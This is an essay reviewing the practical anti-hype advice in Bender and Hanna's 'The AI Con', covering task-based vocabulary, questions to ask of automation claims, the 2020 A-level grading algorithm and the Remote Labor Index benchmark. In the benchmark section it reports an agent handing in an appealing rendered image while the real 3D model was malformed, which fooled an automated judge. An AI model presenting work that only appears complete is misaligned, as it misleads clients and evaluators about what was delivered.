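# How to resist AI hype: the practical advice in Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna's "The AI Con"

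## What the book argues and the vocabulary it recommends

*The AI Con* (2025), by Emily M. Bender and Alex Hanna, is a book for general readers about the marketing of artificial intelligence, the harm they attribute to that marketing, and how to resist it. Bender is a professor of linguistics at the University of Washington. Hanna is a sociologist who used to work on Google's Ethical AI team and now directs research at the Distributed AI Research Institute, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru founded. The two met online in 2020, began using social media to challenge grand claims about AI, and later hosted a podcast on the same theme. They wrote the book in late 2024, at what felt to them like the height of a bubble. HarperCollins and The Bodley Head published it in May 2025, and Vintage published the paperback in October 2026.

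Bender and Hanna want to make the public, and "decision-makers at all levels", resistant to hype. They say their primary goal is to inhibit the next tech bubble, so a useful test of their advice is whether it works on products announced after they wrote it. Most of the book describes the problem in workplaces, social services, art, journalism and science. The seventh and last chapter, "Do You Believe in Hope After Hype?", covers remedies, but the first practical step, in chapter 1, is about word choice.

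Bender and Hanna define hype as the "aggrandizement of some person, artifact, technology, or technique" that you must buy or invest in early, or else miss out. AI hype relies on the same fear. Managers hear that competitors will overtake them, teachers hear that their students will be unprepared, and programmers hear that they will miss their deadlines. AI hype also borrows from science fiction, selling products with a fantasy of thinking machines. Bender and Hanna call the result a con, "a bill of goods you are being sold to line someone's pockets". Although the word suggests deliberate fraud, they allow that some sellers believe their own marketing. They focus on who profits and who gets hurt.

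In many of the book's cases, someone oversells an automated system, people rely on it as advertised, and they or others are harmed. In 2023 the lawyer Steven Schwartz filed a brief that cited precedents from ChatGPT. Opposing counsel could not find some of the cases, and the court fined him. Bender and Hanna also count predictions of human extinction as hype, because they make the technology look powerful and draw attention away from present harms. Readers who reject this claim can still use most of the practical advice.

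Bender and Hanna object to the term "AI" because it names no coherent set of technologies. They argue that sellers use it when they stand to profit from a product's supposed likeness to people. Calculators beat everyone at arithmetic, but nobody sells them as "AI". Bender's encyclopedia entry *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) traces the habit to the phrase's first use, in a grant proposal for a 1956 summer project at Dartmouth College. John McCarthy and his co-authors needed a name for a varied set of problems, one that would appeal to a funder and distance them from cybernetics, a neighbouring field. Bender told National Geographic that companies who say "AI" mean "venture capitalists, please give us money", a remark repeated in the UW Tech Policy Lab's *Science fiction AI is nowhere near reality* (2026).

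The history supports her up to a point. When research funding was scarce, companies sold speech recognition, machine translation and image processing without the "AI" label, which came back into favour in the 2010s when funding returned. But the same encyclopedia entry has a section on AI as a research field, with conferences going back to 1969, so the term is not only a marketing one. It is easy to defend the narrower claim that buyers can learn almost nothing from the label about what a product does.

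### Naming the task

Bender and Hanna's remedy is to speak of automation and to name the task that the computer performs. One word for this is disaggregation. They sort what companies sell as "AI" into five kinds:

1. Decision making, as when a bank lets software approve or reject loans.
2. Classification, as when police match a frame of security video against a database of driving-licence photos.
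3. Recommendation, as when Netflix suggests a film on the strength of earlier viewing.
4. Transcription and translation, which turn information from one format into another, as when software reads number plates in a photograph.
5. Text and image generation, as when someone types a request into ChatGPT and gets plausible-sounding prose. Bender and Hanna prefer "synthetic media machines" to "generative AI" here.

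The sorting is meant to keep people from trusting one product because another works well. When a photo-sharpening tool and a fluent chatbot are both called "AI", each makes the other seem smarter, and people become more willing to accept automation in unrelated areas, such as deciding who gets social benefits.

The claim that AI helps police find suspects can be restated in terms of the task, which is that software compares a face in a video with a large set of photographs and returns a likely match. A listener can then see what to ask, starting with how often the match is wrong and who checks it. Detroit police arrested Robert Williams in January 2020 based on such a match, from a search of 49 million photos. According to Bender and Hanna, the detectives acknowledged the error only when Williams held the printed video frame next to his face.

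The five kinds are hard to apply to a general chatbot. Bender's encyclopedia entry describes the technologies under the "AI" umbrella as separate, purpose-built systems, even where they share components. That fits a program for predicting protein shapes or playing Go, but one person can use a chatbot in a single afternoon to translate a letter, sort photographs and rank job applicants, which covers several of the five kinds. A later version of the advice works better for chatbots. In *We Need to Talk About How We Talk About 'AI'* (2026), Bender and Nanna Inie, a researcher at the IT University of Copenhagen, recommend describing what people use a system to do, often with its input and output, and asking what it is "good for" instead of what it is "good at". Under that rule, readers would classify each use of a system separately. A recruiter who ranks applicants with a text generator is automating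 a decision, and should have to meet the standard for decisions, however the product is marketed.

Disaggregation also lets Bender and Hanna accept machine learning applications that are well scoped, well tested and built on appropriate data. Their examples are spell-checkers, which can now flag a real word in the wrong place, and image processing that shows radiologists which parts of a scan need the closest look. Wilson (2025), who heads a laboratory that builds image classifiers for law enforcement, emphasizes this concession in *What are we talking about when we talk about AI?*, a largely admiring review of the book.

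Bender sounds harsher in person, though her position is much the same. "I don't think AI is a thing," she told the technology news site GeekWire in May 2025, adding that automation has uses and that one has to judge them case by case. She found no acceptable use for generative systems. The closest was dialogue for minor characters in video games, where nobody needs facts, but she rejected that too because the characters might turn out to be bigots. This seems stricter than the book's own criteria. A game studio could limit such a system to a narrow task and test its lines for bigotry, and it is not obvious why good results shouldn't count.

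### The substitute names

Bender and Hanna advise using the name of the task where one exists, such as "automated transcription" or "image classifier". When only the general term will do, they ask readers to imagine scare quotes around "AI" or replace it with something ridiculous. Their favourites include "mathy maths", "a racist pile of linear algebra" and, for the large language models behind chatbots, "stochastic parrots". These models produce text word by word, according to which word is likely to come next. Another favourite is SALAMI, short for Systematic Approaches to Learning Algorithms and Machine Inferences. According to the newsletter Creative Good, the joke came from Stefano Quintarelli, who in 2019 used the new name in familiar questions about AI, such as "Can you possibly fall in love with a SALAMI?"

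The GeekWire interview has two more terms, "conversation simulator" for a chatbot and "synthetic media extruding machine" for the image generator DALL-E. "Extruding" is the useful part because few English verbs for producing sentences avoid implying a mind behind them. Curmudgucation's *In Praise of Extruding AI* (2025) credits the book with solving that problem.

Bender and Hanna also refuse to say that a chatbot "hallucinates" when its output is false. Wilson reports that they object to the word because it trivialises mental illness and implies that the software perceives things. In most sentences, a writer can instead say that the answer was wrong or that the case it cited does not exist. But the habit is hard to break. In *A New Year's Resolution for Everyone*, Williams and Tobin-Miyaji (2026) urged people to stop talking about generative AI as if it were human, yet still wrote of "hallucinations".

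Since the book came out, Bender has extended the advice from nouns to whole sentences. She and Inie object to "ChatGPT helps the students" because it makes the software the actor and hides the people who built it and chose to use it. They recommend making a person the subject instead. They also object to saying that someone "asked" a system something or that it "lied". A longer research paper by Inie, Peter Zukerman and Bender, summarised by Glessmer (2026), sorts wording that makes software sound human into eight categories. In June 2026 Bender and Inie published a guide to rewording in the newsletter Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000. It recommends "probabilistic automation" in place of "artificial intelligence" and "probabilistic, unverified software manipulator" in place of "AI agent".

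### Where the outlook comes from

These ideas predate the book. In 2020 Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller published a paper against the claim that language models "understand" language. Bender's slides for a later talk (Bender, 2022) summarise the starting point, which is that a language is a system of signs, each pairing a form with a meaning. Training a system on text alone gives it only the forms. The meanings lie in what speakers intend and in the world they talk about, so, the argument goes, no amount of text will supply them.

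The paper illustrates its argument with an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two people stranded on separate islands, a story Weil (2023) retold for a wide audience in *You Are Not a Parrot*. The octopus learns which messages tend to follow which, then cuts the cable and replies in place of one of the islanders. It manages small talk, but when a bear attacks the other islander, who asks for help making a weapon out of sticks, the octopus has nothing useful to send because it has no idea what a bear or a stick is. The book's ban on "thinks" and "hallucinates" comes from this argument, as does its image of text coming out of an extruder. The argument is narrower than the slogans, however. Many developers now train models on images and human ratings as well as text, which weakens the premise that they learn only from text. Even if the argument is right, it doesn't show how often a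 given system translates correctly.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" (2021), which Bender wrote with Gebru and two other colleagues, moved from what language models are to the risks of building ever larger ones. It warned about energy use, about training data too vast to document or clear of prejudice, and about readers finding meaning in fluent text when no one meant anything by it. The paper gave language models a lasting nickname, but its more practical legacy is the habit of asking where a system's data came from and who is harmed, which Bender and Hanna later built into their list of questions about automation.

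On 29 July 2022 Bender gave a keynote to cognitive scientists in Toronto about how talk about machines affects people. It became an article, Bender (2024), in *Resisting Dehumanization in the Age of "AI"*. Bender (2024) finds dehumanisation in the research literature, the press and company advertising, and distinguishes six kinds. One is the comparison of the mind to a computer, which elevates the machine by diminishing the person. The talk adds a moral reason for the vocabulary advice, that human-like wording is demeaning, to the 2020 paper's objection that it is inaccurate. The article also explains how to push back and includes an early version of the questions. Bender still gives the talk. In a version for a humanities audience, Bender (2026) defines "AI" as both the collection of products that companies sell under that name and the ideology that automating "intelligence" is possible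 and valuable.

### Can a name prejudge the answer?

Bender and Inie base part of their argument on the computer scientist Drew McDermott, who complained in 1976 that a researcher who names the main loop of a program "UNDERSTAND" is begging the question. He advised calling it "G0034" and then seeing whether anyone could be persuaded that G0034 understands something. A longer extract, in TurnTrout's *Danger of suggestive terminology*, also suggests the alternative of a name that reveals what the program does, such as NODE-NET-INTERSECTION-FINDER.

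That is a good rule, but some of the book's own names break it. Calling a program "UNDERSTAND" assumes that it understands, which a researcher ought to show, and calling one a "stochastic parrot" assumes that it doesn't. "Racist pile of linear algebra" contains an empirical claim that is true of some systems and untested for others. Whether "unverified", in the 2026 phrase for agents, is accurate depends on whether somebody has checked the particular installation. "Automated transcription" passes McDermott's test easily, and "synthetic text" more or less passes.

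Bender and Hanna can fairly reply that the rude names are obviously jokes, while companies promote "reasoning" and "intelligence" to the public in earnest and with large marketing budgets. No wording is perfectly neutral, either. Technology and Society's *On the Speculative Terminology Surrounding AI* points out that even "crunching numbers" is a metaphor that emphasizes the mechanical side. Still, a hospital committee deciding whether to buy a transcription system should write "transcription system" in its minutes, because members who call it a parrot will find it harder to notice if it works.

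Bender also helped test whether rewording changes minds. In *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Druga and colleagues (2024) showed 954 people eight pairs of short pitches for fictional products, with human-like wording in only one pitch of each pair. Participants picked the product they would trust more. When they chose for themselves, they took the human-like version 2,544 times and the plain one 2,441 times, a difference that chance could easily explain. Results varied by product. The human-like pitch helped a personal assistant and one legal adviser but hurt another legal adviser.

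This is a problem for anyone who expects new words to correct misplaced trust, though the test was mild. People had to choose one product from each pair, even if they trusted neither. The product names, such as "Judy" and "DermAI Scan", were the same in both versions. One participant who had read the plain pitch for a self-driving goods vehicle still explained the choice in terms of trusting "AI". Inie and colleagues also did not test insulting names or observe anyone using a product.

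The better argument for task names is that people can check a task and hold somebody responsible for the result. This holds even if the names don't reduce trust. Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) makes this case for government, where operational wording in a contract or rule makes it easier to hold developers and agencies responsible for what their systems do.

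## Questions to ask of a claim about automation

Once readers have named the task, they can ask whether the system does it, and what happens to people when it doesn't. Bender and Hanna supply questions to ask on pages 165 to 168 of the last chapter. Mulvihill, reviewing that chapter in *CBR*, quotes the ones about what the system automates, how it was evaluated, who benefits, who is harmed and "what recourse do they have". Bender gave others in her interview with GeekWire and in lectures. The combined list has eight questions, with the quickest to check first.

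1. What goes in and what comes out? A good answer is specific enough to check, such as "a recording of a medical appointment goes in and a transcript comes out". "An AI colleague for your clinic" is a bad answer, because no result would count as failure.
2. Could the input be enough to produce the output? A recording contains the words people spoke, so a transcript is at least possible. Bender warns about products that claim to predict criminality or employability from a photo or a voice. In 2023 Jared Mumm, a professor at Texas A&M University, pasted his students' essays into ChatGPT and asked whether it had written them. Nothing he pasted in recorded who the author was, but the output was yes, and Bender and Hanna report that he gave the whole class incomplete grades.
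3. Where did the training data come from? A good answer gives the source, the dates, the languages and the people who chose the labels. A bad one gives only the size. Bender objects to treating a dataset as representative because it is huge, when people have decided at every stage what to collect and what to filter out.
4. How did anyone test the system, and does the test resemble the real job? Machine translation can work well on newspapers in a few dominant languages and fail badly on asylum claims in a minority dialect. A high score on news text is therefore a bad answer for an immigration office.
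5. How did the company treat the workers? Bender's example from 2026 is OpenAI's boast that it made ChatGPT Health in consultation with 260 physicians, who annotated 600,000 outputs. That is about 2,300 each. A good answer would add what they earned and under what conditions.
6. Who benefits if everyone assumes the output is accurate? The seller nearly always does, which proves nothing. But a manager who has already dismissed the typists also has a reason not to count the transcription errors.
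7. Who could get hurt? Bender asks in particular whether anyone could use the system for surveillance or harassment, or to deny people their rights. A good answer gives error rates for the groups most at risk, and a bad one gives a single average.
8. What recourse do those people have? A good answer names someone who can overturn the decision before it does damage. A contact form is a bad answer, and so is an appeal that runs the same software again.

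If the input could not possibly be enough, a reader can stop at the second question, since more computing power won't help. The questions about input, data and testing concern whether a claim is true, while those about workers, benefit, harm and recourse concern whether anyone should use the system even if it works. In *Is AI a con?*, a review of the book, Munn values the second group because people can ask those questions without engineering knowledge, and the industry then has to explain.

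### How the list has changed

In her slides for a lecture on 16 April 2025, a few weeks before the book came out, Bender lists five questions. They ask what exactly the task is, whether the input could be enough to do it, what data the developers used for training and how they validated that data, who gains if people trust the output, and whether anyone could use the system for surveillance or to deny people their rights.

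By 10 February 2026, when Bender gave the Katz lecture at the University of Washington, she had added a sixth question, about the treatment of data workers. She had also changed the question about validation to cover the system instead of the data. The second change is more useful to a buyer, because a company can check its data carefully and still sell a system that nobody has tested.

The question about workers was new to the slides, but Bender had already asked in the GeekWire interview whether the workers received fair pay. That interview also has the sharpest wording of the question about testing, which is whether the evaluation "truly" models the task. Neither set of slides includes the question about recourse, so the book is better on that point. Mulvihill doesn't quote the question about sufficient input, though the chapter may well contain it.

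### The algorithm that graded A-levels

In chapter 1, Bender and Hanna mention the A-level results of August 2020 as a case of automation that fell short of its goal. The exams that decide university places in England had been cancelled because of the pandemic, and the regulator, Ofqual, needed another way to produce grades.

Ofqual had the clear task of giving each student the grade they would most likely have earned in the exam. Ofqual's *Awarding GCSE, AS, A level, advanced extension awards and extended project qualifications* (2020) explains the method. Teachers submitted a predicted grade for every student in each subject and ranked the students. The algorithm then predicted how many of each grade the school would have received, based on its past results in that subject and on how the 2020 students had done in earlier exams compared with previous years' students. The ranking determined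 who got which grade. If the algorithm predicted three A*s, the top grade, for a large class, the three highest-ranked students got them, even if the teacher had proposed six. Where a school had fewer than 15 students in a subject, the teachers' grades counted for more.

The main weakness concerns the second question. A school's history helps predict how a whole year group will do, but it is a poor guide to one student's performance. In a large class, the student's rank was the only personal information that counted. UnHerd called the process "closer to buying car insurance than taking an exam". A brilliant student at a school with poor past results had little chance of a top grade.

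When Ofqual tested it on 2019 data, the algorithm put more than 90% of students within one grade of their real result in 51 of 55 subjects. This is a lenient standard, because a student can lose a university place over one grade. The test also used information that was unavailable in 2020. George Constantinides, a professor at Imperial College London, told the Science Media Centre that Ofqual had ranked the 2019 students by their exam marks, while teachers ranked the 2020 students, who never took the exam. He concluded that the test overstated the algorithm's accuracy.

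According to Ofqual's *A level results 2020* (2020), the algorithm left 58.7% of teachers' grades unchanged. It lowered 35.6% by one grade, 3.3% by two and 0.2% by three, a total of 39.1%. It raised 2.26%, according to Tes' *A levels 2020* (2020). England had 718,000 entries, so the algorithm lowered about 280,000 grades.

A lowered grade was not necessarily wrong. Teachers told Ofqual that they had generally predicted how students would do on a good day. Their grades would have raised the share of A*s from 7.7% in 2019 to 13.9%, and some schools were more generous than others, which was unfair to students with strict teachers. Even after the algorithm's cuts, the share of A and A* grades was higher than in 2019. Bender and Hanna miss this because none of their questions is about what would happen without the system. Readers should ask that too, because knowing whether an automated decision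 is good or bad isn't enough to know whether the alternative would be better.

Identifying who suffered is also harder than it looks. Students in small classes gained, because their teachers' optimistic grades counted for more. Ofqual's *Annex Q* (2020) found similar adjustments across socio-economic groups. The gap between teachers' grades and final grades was larger for better-off students at the top grades and for poorer students at lower grades. Constantinides expected the algorithm to penalise schools that were good at helping weaker students catch up.

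Students had little recourse. Only a school could appeal, and only over a faulty procedure or wrong data. Students who thought their school had misjudged them could sit an exam in the autumn, which was late for a university course starting around then. Protest was more effective. *Changes to awarding of GCSE, AS and A level* (2020) records that on 17 August the authorities gave every student the higher of the teacher's grade and the algorithm's. Bender and Hanna write that teachers' assessments replaced the algorithm's grades, which is nearly right, but students kept the algorithm's grade where it was higher.

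Ofqual's *Appeals for GCSE, AS and A level* (2020) counts 1,355 appeals for A-levels and the related AS-levels by mid-November, of which 995 changed a grade. Of the 1,355 appeals, 1,235 claimed that the school had sent in wrong data. After the reversal, few students had any reason to challenge the algorithm, so these figures can't show how the appeals process would have handled 280,000 lowered grades. But its designers had built it for isolated mistakes, and it offered no grounds for objecting to the method itself.

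### The Remote Labor Index

The same questions apply to claims about general-purpose AI agents, programs that carry out a job in many steps on their own. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 240 freelance projects, mostly from freelancers on the marketplace Upwork. The projects included 3D models of jewellery, animated advertisements, floor plans and games. In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of them to a professional standard. In November 2026 Anthropic's page for its model Claude Fable 5.2 listed a score of 41.3%. The previous version, Fable 5.1, had scored 17.9%, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had scored 20.8%.

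The task is well defined. An agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. The input is very probably sufficient, because a professional has already done each job and supplied the brief for it. The jobs are substantial, with a median of 11.5 hours of human work and a price of $200.

The best part is the testing, in which evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good. Three people judge each project independently, and in the 2025 study they agreed 94.4% of the time. Many of the early failures were obvious, such as an empty file or an eight-second video when the client had ordered eight minutes.

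The index uses human judges, and this affects its scores. *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, a 2026 update from the Center for AI Safety, reports a trial of an automated judge. It gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9% where people gave 6.3%, and Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8% where people gave 8.3%. For one project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to make an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but the 3D model that the picture was supposed to show was a malformed block, which a judge would notice only by opening the 3D file. Anyone quoting a score from the index should therefore find out who or what judged the work. For the 41.3%, Anthropic refers readers to the model's system card, the technical report that accompanies a release.

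The set-up has changed too. In 2025 an attempt cost $2.34 on average, and one of the set-ups stopped after an hour by default. For the 2026 update, the Center for AI Safety allowed up to 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a budget of $50 per project, or $150 for Fable 5. A second agent criticised the work and sent it back for revision. Fable 5 reached 15.8% with this set-up. So the rise since 2025 comes partly from better equipment and more money. The higher scores are still real, because customers can buy the same things, but a firm that gives an agent five minutes and no tools should expect worse results.

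Does the index resemble real work? It does in part. Mazeika and colleagues left out projects that require talking with a client or a team, and they told their agents not to ask questions, so the test is easier than a job. They also left out most writing because AI systems could already do many of those projects, which makes the remaining work harder to automate than the freelance market as a whole. The share of freelance work that Fable 5.2 can do could therefore be higher or lower than 41.3%.

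In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on these benchmarks to go along with real usefulness, but they argue that the tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that software can take over a whole profession. A test by their employer, the research group Epoch AI, supports their argument. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models tasks from Epoch's own work, and none met the standard the group expects of an employee.

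Hanna told GeekWire in May 2025 that AI would not take people's jobs but would make them worse, as there were few cases of tools replacing work outright. The first results from the index, five months later, fit her view very well. The latest results do not fit it for self-contained projects, where an agent now matches the professional about two times in five. Hong's result suggests that Hanna may still be right about whole jobs.

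The index helps much less with the remaining questions. Mazeika and colleagues report paying freelancers between $15 and $200 for each past project, with an average of $41, but this was the price of a copy of finished work, so it shouldn't be read as a wage. The score doesn't show where the models' training data came from or how the people who labelled it were paid and treated. Anthropic and clients who want cheap design work benefit from a high score, while freelancers in the same trades stand to lose income. The score also doesn't show who pays when a client accepts a design for a bathroom that can't be built.

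### Does missing information mean hype?

Companies often don't answer these questions. Mulvihill quotes Bender and Hanna's advice that missing information about how a system works is "a good indication that you're looking at pure hype".

A seller with good test results usually wants to publish them, so a seller who publishes none probably has weaker ones. But some secrecy makes scores more trustworthy. Mazeika and colleagues keep 230 of their 240 projects private so that developers can't train models on the answers.

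Ofqual's secrecy was worse. According to UnHerd, the Royal Statistical Society offered two experts to advise on the algorithm, but Ofqual wanted them to sign an agreement not to comment on it publicly for five years. Ofqual also ignored a parliamentary committee's call to publish the method before the results. This secrecy kept outsiders from finding the algorithm's faults while there was still time to fix them, though it didn't make the algorithm inaccurate. Critics found several faults within days of publication.

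It is sounder to treat an undocumented claim as unsupported and not rely on it until the seller documents it. Missing documentation is reason enough to turn down a purchase, but saying that the product doesn't work is a separate claim that needs its own evidence. A committee member who calls the product "pure hype" can lose the argument to a single good demonstration, so it is safer to say "they haven't shown us that it works."

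### Is correct output correct by chance?

Bender has also given a reason to distrust chatbots whatever their makers disclose. In a November 2024 lecture at Harvey Mudd College, reported in The Student Life's *Emily Bender on AI as a ‘stochastic parrot’*, she said that when a language model's output is correct, "that is just by chance". She compared consulting one to asking a Magic 8 Ball, a toy that gives a random answer when shaken.

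Taken literally, the comparison to a Magic 8 Ball is false. A Magic 8 Ball cannot produce an acceptable floor plan, and it does not get better from one year to the next. Agents built on language models went from 2.5% to 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index in 13 months. Mathematics provides even clearer evidence. In July 2024 AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system built around a language model, solved the hardest problem of that year's International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. It wrote the proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. A single wrong step would make the check fail, so luck is not a plausible explanation.

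A more charitable reading follows from Bender's argument about form and meaning. On this reading, the same process produces true and false sentences and is not designed to select for truth, so a true sentence is a kind of accident, even if it happens often. But this no longer describes how developers build these systems, because they also train models on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and reinforce whatever led to a correct answer. In those subjects, at least, training favors correct answers.

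Munn makes a different objection, that a simulation of thinking is good enough in many fields. For example, a client who needs a logo doesn't care whether the software understood the brief.

In the February 2026 lecture, Bender still spoke of "synthetic text extruding machines". She contrasted them with protein-folding models, which are built on carefully constructed datasets and which biologists have found useful. She said that people who call their work "AI" should have to make clear why it isn't "slop". This is a better standard than chance because somebody can meet it. The index and the Olympiad proof meet it for the tasks they cover.

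Her warning still applies where checking is hard. A chatbot's wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones, so the reader needs another way to tell them apart. A mathematician can check a proof in Lean, and a client can open the 3D file. Someone who asks a chatbot about a drug dose usually has no such test available, and a score for floor plans doesn't show how often the dose is right.

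## Ridicule and the refusal of synthetic media

Bender and Hanna recommend laughing at claims that are too silly to be worth asking eight questions about. They call this "ridicule as praxis" (praxis is an academic word for putting ideas into practice). It means mocking inflated claims regularly and in public as a form of resistance.

Bender and Hanna began ridiculing AI hype in a private group chat, which they and three other researchers had kept going after writing two papers together about the data and tests behind machine learning. Bender told the story in an interview with Hendrix (2023), *Your Guides Through the Hellscape of AI Hype*. In 2022 she came across a blog post by Blaise Agüera y Arcas, a vice president at Google, that was too long to critique in writing. According to Because Language's *The A.I. Con*, a podcast interview from May 2025, the computer scientist Margaret Mitchell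 had already suggested handling such cases in the style of *Mystery Science Theater 3000*, a television comedy in which a man and his robot companions talk over bad films. Hanna had grown up watching the show, though Bender had never seen it.

Bender and Hanna streamed the first session in August 2022. They had planned to finish the post in an hour but needed three. The streams became the podcast *Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000* the following spring.

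### The method in one episode

The second session, *"Can Machines Learn To Behave?" Part 2* (2022), shows how Bender and Hanna work. They put the post on a shared screen, read it aloud and stop wherever something bothers them. Where the text has "AIs", they say "mathy maths". Bender had read the whole post some weeks before, but Hanna had only skimmed it, because they wanted to record first reactions.

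Early on, Bender and Hanna discuss the 1956 Dartmouth researchers' belief that people could describe every aspect of learning precisely enough for a machine to simulate it. Bender asks whether those researchers knew what was then known about learning. It is a good question, but neither host knows who attended. Hanna guesses Marvin Minsky, who co-wrote the proposal, and Seymour Papert, who had no part in it.

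Bender's discussion of the word "predictive" is better. In machine learning, she explains, a system "predicts" when it labels data that its developers held back and whose labels somebody already knows, whereas in ordinary English, to predict is to say what will happen. She thinks this confusion helps sell systems that supposedly predict where crimes will happen.

The post says that rules and brute force eventually beat expert humans at checkers and chess, and Hanna wants to see the citation. Bender opens note 17 and finds no source, only an explanation of why computers took longer to win at Go. The claim is still true, since IBM's chess computer Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997, and a missing citation is only a reason to look further. Hanna then brings up an article by the historian Nathan Ensmenger on how chess came to stand for intelligence, helped by its ranking system and by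 Cold War rivalry. That history gives listeners a reason to doubt what a win at chess proves, which matters more than whether the note cited a source.

A reader can do all of this with any company announcement by reading it aloud, swapping the vocabulary, checking the notes, and asking who would know. It would be wise to look up the answers before publishing.

### What the laughter is supposed to do

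The points about prediction and chess don't depend on the jokes, but the jokes make an hour of bad prose bearable. Bender said on a later episode of Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 that the ridicule is meant to be cathartic. She also told GeekWire that ridicule feels empowering and builds the habit of thinking "I don't have to accept your ridiculous claims".

Ridicule is also expected to counter the claims themselves. This Is Hell!'s *Recognizing AI Hype and How People Can Fight Back* presents it as a way to point out that the emperor has no clothes and that AI output is "mid", slang for mediocre. 404 Media's *Ridicule as Praxis* credits it with keeping companies' claims in check.

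Most of the people Bender and Hanna mocked never responded, but there was one partial success. In 2023 Microsoft researchers published a paper that found "sparks" of general intelligence in GPT-4, and it cited a 1994 statement on IQ that Hanna calls racist. After criticism, the lead author removed the citation, so a specific, checkable complaint did work. But Bender told Hendrix that she couldn't credit the show with the removal, because she had also been complaining on Twitter, and Hanna objected that the paper's approach to intelligence had not changed.

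The show was still running in September 2026, when Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Manifesting the End of Tech Bro Manifestos* (2026) took on blog posts by Bill Gates and Mark Zuckerberg, and Sam Altman's announcement that "the Singularity" had already begun. Such posts remain a fair target. "It is mid" is less convincing now that agents match professionals on about two in five of the freelance projects described above. Unlike jokes about who is making money from the claim, jokes about poor quality stop working when the quality improves.

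### Mocking your friends

Bender and Hanna recommend ridiculing friends as well as executives. If a friend posts AI-generated art on Instagram, they advise readers to make fun of it and troll the friend (p. 171), because synthetic media is "cheap and tacky." Mulvihill, who quotes the passage, takes it as a deliberate provocation.

The advice to ridicule synthetic media that friends post is the weakest in the chapter. A friend who posts a picture of a dragon usually isn't asking anyone to believe something, unlike a vice president who writes a 64-minute article of claims about machine understanding. People who look for synthetic media also often accuse the wrong person. *What Do We Mean When We Say 'F\*ck AI'?* (Luccioni and LaCroix, 2026) describes writers who lost book deals, prizes and jobs over suspicions of AI use, with Black and other nonwhite authors disproportionately affected. Detection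 software doesn't solve this problem, because early studies found it biased against non-native speakers of English. At the least, readers should keep quiet unless the friend has said how they made the picture.

One objection to ridicule is that it repels the people it is meant to persuade. The following experiments show that people who use AI already face a good deal of disapproval, but they can't settle whether the objection is right because none of them involved mockery.

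Niszczota and Grützner (2026), in *Antisocial behavior towards large language model users*, measured how much people would pay to punish those who use language models. One group counted emojis in five pictures for a bonus of 20p each, and some of them could press a button to see a language model's answer. Then 491 people in the UK each received 40p, which they could keep or spend on destroying the others' bonuses. Each penny spent destroyed 5p of a bonus, and the spender gained nothing. Every target had a perfect score, so nobody was punishing bad work. Participants destroyed more of a person's bonus the more that person had used the model, with an average of 36% destroyed for someone who had used it for all five pictures.

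Not all of that 36% is a reaction to AI, since some players in such games burn other people's money without any grievance. Counting emojis also has no point except the effort, which makes a shortcut look like cheating. Even so, people paid real money to burn strangers' money. The results were also bad news for those who refuse AI, because participants punished people who merely reported not using the model more than people whose non-use they could see.

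Workplace studies have had similar results. *AI-Induced Social Erosion* (2026) describes research by the software company Atlassian in which employees were less willing to recommend a colleague for a project once the colleague disclosed using AI, even though the work was equally good. *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025) reports an experiment in which workers relied on AI less when an evaluator could see their reliance on it. The experimenter also paid workers to rank 20 others by how many answers they would get right in a later job. A worker whose accuracy was 10 percentage points lower could rank higher by having relied less on AI. An evaluator might reasonably wonder how much of the accuracy was the worker's own, so the lower ranking of those who relied more on AI need not be prejudice.

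People respond to disapproval by hiding what they do. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) suggests that freelancers have particular reason to hide AI use because they depend on public reviews. Trolling a friend may therefore teach the friend to stop mentioning the software without changing their mind about it. That would be awkward for Bender and Hanna, who want the law to require disclosure.

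### Strategic refusal

Bender and Hanna also recommend "strategic refusal". They ask readers not to use synthetic media or supply companies with data for it, and to get information from trusted sources instead of a chatbot. Unlike ridiculing a claim, refusing a product can mean giving up something useful.

In short, the advice is "don't click the sparkles", after the icon that marks AI features in many programs. A host of Because Language opened the book in Adobe Acrobat and counted six buttons for the AI assistant, with a seventh when he selected some text. At Hanna's institute, a button for Google's Gemini replaced the one for archiving email, and the institute got the Gemini button disabled. She says Google will remove it for customers who complain enough. Bender goes further and tries never to read synthetic text at all.

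She has several reasons for refusing synthetic media. Someone who reads an automatic summary can't tell what it left out. Image generators replace commissioned work such as magazine illustration, which is how most working artists earn a living and develop their skill. She also sees talk of inevitability as an attempt to take away people's agency, so she thinks refusing has value even before it affects sales.

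Bender's case against using chatbots as search engines would hold even if their answers were accurate. Bender and Hanna defend friction in finding information, meaning the effort of looking through sources, comparing them and deciding which to trust. They argue that seamlessness mostly benefits companies. In the slides for her February 2026 lecture, Bender borrows the idea that a chatbot "seals" knowledge. A single fluent answer hides who is speaking and what else there is to read, both of which a page of search results shows. She doesn't object to software that finds documents, and would even allow a language model as one component, as long as it presents an article as possibly relevant and not as the answer.

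Friction is worth having when the effort teaches something. Bender's example, in Hendrix (2025), *Taking on the AI Con*, is the student essay, which teachers assign for what students learn by writing it. Hunting for a pharmacy's opening hours seems to teach little. A chatbot can also lead people to sources they would have missed. Hedvig Skirgård, the other host of Because Language, told Bender and Hanna that she lists the papers she plans to cite and asks ChatGPT what else she should read. It once suggested a paper by Chinese authors whom nobody in her circle had mentioned, and she looked at it. Bender replied that it was good to have a specific use with results she could verify, but that the software would have its own biases and a reference librarian would be better. Bender is probably right on both points, and Skirgård agreed that she should talk to her librarian more. But Skirgård kept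 the friction that matters by judging the paper herself.

Bender rejects even synthetic video-game dialogue, the use she came closest to accepting. She explained to GeekWire that players look for "a certain kind of truth in fictional experiences".

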